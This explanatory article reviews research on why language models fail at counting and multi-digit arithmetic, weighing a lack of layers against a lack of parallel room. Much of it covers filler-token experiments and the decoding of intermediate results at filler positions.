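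Items scattered through a longer text are harder to count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested twelve groups of models with reasoning switched off, on passages of about 1,000 tokens. The median accuracy was 100% for 3 target items, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. This decline is steeper than independent mistakes would produce. If each item had the same independent chance of being miscounted, 30% accuracy at 10 items would imply about 70% at 3 and 9% at 20. A shortage of layers would not explain the failure at 20 items either if a model had a few dozen layers and used one per item. With reasoning switched on, average accuracy over all counts and passage lengths rose by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

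### When the collapse looks like a lack of layers

One set of results has the shape that a depth limit would produce. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Tianxiang Dai and Jonathan Fan of Stanford University gave 205 models sequences of identical items, such as a's separated by commas. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. Across results with and without reasoning, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically dropped from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths about a tenth of the capacity.

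Other results in the study are evidence against depth as the cause. One leading model could count a's up to 89 when commas separated them but only up to 19 when section signs did, even though its layers were the same. When the count exceeded their capacity, many models gave round numbers or answers off by exactly 50 or 100. If a model stopped adding because it ran out of layers, it would more likely repeat the largest number it could reach.

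The internal activations are also evidence against a shortage of layers. In six open models, Dai and Fan could read the count from early layers with 69% to 96% accuracy, but accuracy fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer. If the models were short of layers, their best estimates should come near the end. Beyond the models' capacity, the early estimate seems to have lost resolution. It still rose with the true count, but in most of the models less than half as steeply as it did within capacity, and the researchers could not read the exact number from any layer they examined.

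The models may nevertheless count partly in sequence. Dai and Fan replaced the activations at the last eight to twelve items with those from a sequence of a different length, left the text unchanged, and let the model continue to a new set of items. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the final answer was exactly the other sequence's count plus the number of new items in 10 of 13 cases. The same happened in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases in two other models. So these models can carry a running count forward instead of averaging over the whole list again. Each update could cover many items at once, so the result doesn't imply one serial step per item.

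In the 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without reasoning, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the reasoning runs typically used 224 times as many output tokens. The extra passes provide more depth, so depth alone was not enough to raise capacity. The models may have been unable to use those passes, because the items are all the letter "a" and a model that writes "37" has no way to mark which "a" it has reached.

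A task with named objects avoids this difficulty. Dai and Fan gave models the positions of four objects and a list of swaps, much like the rearranged cups. Turning reasoning on increased the number of swaps that models could follow in 12 of 13 cases, by a median factor of 4.6, while their counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07. Swap tracking is therefore more likely than counting to be limited by a shortage of serial steps, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. But written reasoning also lets a model look up earlier swaps again and record each object's place exactly, so part of the gain could come from better access to the information.

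## Filler tokens: more parallel room, the same number of layers

A model may fail to answer directly because it has too few layers or too few positions to compute in. To separate these explanations, researchers put meaningless text, such as "1 2 3 4 5" or a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Each of these filler tokens has its own vector in every layer, so a hundred of them give the model a hundred more positions to compute in.

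Unlike a chain of thought, filler tokens add no serial steps. They are the same for every problem, so they record no intermediate results for a later pass to use. Attention can move information from one filler position to the next, but each move also takes it up a layer, so the number of layers still limits the longest chain of steps from question to answer.

Four-digit multiplication shows how more positions could help. In "What is 8331 times 5015?", 8331 comes before 5015, so the vectors at its digits cannot contain any information about 5015. With filler after the question, sixteen positions could each compute one partial product, and later layers could add them up. Without filler, the model has to fit this work into the few vectors at the end of the prompt and at the answer's digits.

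If adding filler tokens turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model had enough layers for that problem, so a lack of depth alone did not cause the mistake. If filler doesn't help, the cause remains unclear, because the model may have too few layers or may never have learned to use the extra positions.

### What filler can add in theory

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve every problem in TC0 and no others. Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier theorem gave only the upper bound. With enough filler and suitable weights, a transformer of fixed depth could therefore add, multiply and count at any length, as long as its precision grows with the logarithm of that length.

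*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) describes how a transformer can use filler tokens to evaluate a circuit. It assigns one filler token to each gate and one to each wire between gates. One transformer layer copies the gates' values to the wires, and the next uses them to compute the values of the next gates. Each circuit layer therefore takes two transformer layers, and a circuit with more gates per layer needs more filler tokens but no more transformer layers.

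They also prove that filler cannot make up for a lack of precision. If each internal number has a fixed number of bits, a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens can compute everything in AC0, including sums of two numbers, but nothing outside it. Products and counts are outside AC0, so the transformer cannot compute them.

London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to decide whether a string of up to 300 bits contains an odd number of ones. Without filler, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. A version in which every position could attend to the whole string was nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and a version with one filler token per bit did better still. But the models needed extra training targets. For example, filler token 5 had to predict whether the string contained at least five ones. With only the final answer as a target, no version beat chance at any length.

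*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* reports that, on the same task, replacing the written steps with dots did not extend the lengths a transformer could learn. The extra positions seem to help only if training shows the model what to compute there.

### Small models that had to learn to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, reached a similar conclusion with a different problem. They trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether a list contains three items that add up to zero when you add each digit place separately and keep only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0.

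This problem suits filler well because each filler token can add one pair of items, and the next layer can check whether a third item cancels the sum. The answer position then only has to check whether there was a match at any filler token. A longer list has more pairs, so it needs more filler tokens but no more layers.

On lists of twelve three-digit items, the model got 100% right with filler and 66% without, which was close to guessing, even though the version without filler had gone through its training data five times as often. However, half of the filler model's training examples had all the pair sums written out in place of the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, with lists of fourteen items, accuracy stayed at about 71%, the same as without filler. They also tried training examples in which later written steps depended on earlier results, but in eight of nine runs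 these didn't help the models use the dots.

Filler tokens did not improve the performance of commercial models of that period, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, on common question-answering and mathematics tests. Pfau and colleagues expected integer addition to be too simple for filler tokens to help large models.

### Gains in large models without special training

More recent models benefit from filler tokens on arithmetic, without any training on filler. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on nested expressions with five to seven operations. When the numbers 1 to 100 followed the problem in the prompt, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 58.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 44.0% to 52.2% for Claude Opus 4. GPT-4 stayed at about 10% and GPT-4o at about 15%.

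Showing the problem ten times worked about as well for Opus 4.5 (59.8%). Repeating the problem also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 25.0% to 33.3%, while counting left it at 26.2%. This is consistent with models lacking room for parallel computation, because every digit in the second copy comes after the full first copy, so the model can use the whole problem when processing that digit.

Baherwani and colleagues ran a broader test in July 2026, with 13 models, 17 types of filler and 1,000 problems for each of three tasks. The table shows how many percentage points the models gained or lost when the researchers put the numbers from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens, between the question and the answer. It leaves out three models whose replies the researchers could not begin with "Answer:".

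| Model | Four-digit products | Nested operations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.0 | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +7.3 | −1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +5.7 | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +4.8 | +8.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | +4.3 | +0.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +3.1 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.0 | +10.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −0.1 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| GLM-5 | −3.0 | +1.5 |

Changes of two or three points may be due to chance. On the third task, counting the variables that a short piece of code assigns, all 17 types of filler helped Qwen3-235B. Most of the other models already made almost no mistakes on it.

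Baherwani and colleagues put the largest gain at 13 points. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three models missing from the table, gained 30 points on nested operations. That figure is probably inflated because the researchers had to discard the replies in which the model reasoned in words. Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% in a setup where they discarded many such replies, but only 57.0% when they began the reply with "Answer:".

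On nested operations, only models that already got more than 30% right clearly improved with filler. When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B themselves, it got 0.9% right with ten solved examples, and no filler changed that. They conclude that a model needs some ability at a task before filler can help. The lack of improvement is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model has too few layers or that it never learned to evaluate such expressions.

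### What researchers decoded at the filler positions

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model computes anything at the filler positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) looked for intermediate results at those positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The table gives both models' accuracy with and without filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
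|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add to it (the age at which Mozart died plus 93) | 54% → 72% | – |
| Recall and add two numbers (the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The equations are the best test of arithmetic because the model doesn't have to recall any facts. In one problem, bec is 50, cad is twice bec minus 21, and the question asks for twice cad minus 29. The model has to ignore the other variables and work out 100, 79, 158 and 129. Each of these steps depends on the one before, so there is little to do in parallel, yet filler helped DeepSeek more here than on any other task. Filler can still help with such a chain, for example by letting separate positions find the right variables and hold the intermediate values, instead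 of one vector doing all of this. (Kimi K2's equations were slightly easier than DeepSeek's.)

Brauer and colleagues applied the model's scoring step to the vectors at the filler positions to read the intermediate results. When DeepSeek added two atomic numbers, one number was clearest at the first few filler tokens and the other at later ones. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both numbers still appeared but the correct sum did not.

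In the chain of equations, the intermediate values were spread across the filler positions and appeared in the same order through the layers as at the answer position without filler. When DeepSeek wrote out its steps, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. With filler, the model therefore seems to spread one ordinary pass over more positions rather than carry out a hidden version of the written steps. The comparison is visual and covers one task.

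The researchers also built a decoding procedure that doesn't need the right answers. When DeepSeek solved an equation correctly, the procedure ranked the value in the middle of the chain (79 in the example) among its top two numbers 82% of the time. It found both atomic numbers in 35% of DeepSeek's correct additions and 74% of Kimi K2's.

Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching to test whether DeepSeek uses these values. They copied the stored activations at the filler positions from one chain of equations into a second chain. On average, this moved the first chain's answer from about 236th to 15th in the ranking of possible next tokens. DeepSeek wrote that answer in only 6.4% of cases, and more often the copying only disrupted the second chain's original answer. In additions of two atomic numbers, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93%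 of the effect of copying the whole filler region. The answer therefore depends on what DeepSeek stores at particular filler positions.

This doesn't prove that the extra room caused the higher accuracy. With filler present, DeepSeek's answer position attends much less to the question and much more to the filler, so it may only be getting information through the filler that it would otherwise have read directly from the question.

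### Gains when the filler cannot see the question

Different fillers of the same length don't always help equally, which suggests that extra room isn't all that matters. Baherwani and colleagues found that random tokens improved Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on nested operations but not on products. For Qwen3-235B, the types of filler that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no solved examples helped most when it had five or ten. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, when DeepSeek had to recall one number and add to it, it scored about ten points lower with scrambled numbers or letters as filler than with ordered ones.

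The order of the filler can also matter. On the variable-counting task, 50 tokens of animal names followed by 50 tokens of Fibonacci numbers gave Qwen3-235B most of the gain it got from animal names alone. When the Fibonacci numbers came first, the model did worse than with Fibonacci numbers alone, although it had the same number of positions.

Some filler also disrupts the form of the answer. A hundred tokens of animal names lowered Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on four-digit products from 90.6% to about zero, because the model began writing long texts instead of just a number. Greenblatt found that counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on nested expressions from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%. Such drops are not evidence that a model has too few layers, and they suggest that some gains could come from filler that happens to prompt the model to answer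 in the expected form.

The strongest evidence against extra computation comes from blocking attention. Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to any earlier text, so nothing they computed could depend on the problem. The answer could still attend to both the question and the filler. The model's accuracy on four-digit products was:

| Setup | No filler | Ordinary filler | Filler that can't see earlier text |
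|---|---|---|---|
| No solved examples, counting numbers | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| Ten solved examples, random numbers | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

The gain in the first row remained almost unchanged, so extra computation on the problem cannot explain it. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or that the shift in token positions may matter. The gains are small and come from one model, so other models may benefit for different reasons.

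Moving the filler gives a less clear result. For Claude Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" raised accuracy on products by 8.9 points when it came after the question, but by only 1.6 points when it came before. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler before the question on their tasks. We would expect this if filler helps by adding computation, because earlier positions cannot use a question that comes later. But the blocked filler in Qwen3-235B still helped, even though it could not use the question either. The filler's position between question and answer may therefore matter for some other reason.

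The same blocking test on DeepSeek V3's equations would be more informative. If accuracy fell from 61% back towards 31% when the filler tokens could not attend to the equations, the gain would have come from computation at the filler positions.

### Too few layers, too little room, or neither

Those equations are the best evidence so far that a model can fail because it has too few positions to compute in. DeepSeek failed on 69% of them without filler and 39% with it. So for at least 30% of the equations, its layers were enough once it had more positions, and the decoded values suggest that it used those positions to work on the problem.

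Filler tokens reduced Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate on four-digit products from 28% to 18%. They add no layers, so too few layers cannot be the full explanation for at least a third of the original failures. Too little parallel room is a plausible explanation, but nobody outside Anthropic can run the blocking test on this model. Qwen3-235B got some products right only with blocked filler. Neither a lack of layers nor a lack of room explains its original mistakes on those products, because the blocked positions did no computation on the problem.

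Most of the failures on nested operations remain unexplained. With filler, Opus 4.5 still got 43% of these problems wrong, and Qwen3.5-397B did no better than without it. These models may have too few layers for such expressions, or they may not have learned to use their layers or the filler well enough. DeepSeek's failures to add two atomic numbers are also unexplained. It often found both numbers, but it may have found one too late for the remaining layers to add them.

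The filler experiments on large models did not include hundred-digit sums or long lists of items, so they don't show whether filler would help with those tasks. Filler alone would probably not have helped the small transformers that failed to learn four-digit multiplication from just the answers, since Pfau and colleagues' model also failed when its training examples contained only dots. We also can't expect filler to help a model follow a very long list of swaps, because that problem is probably outside TC0.
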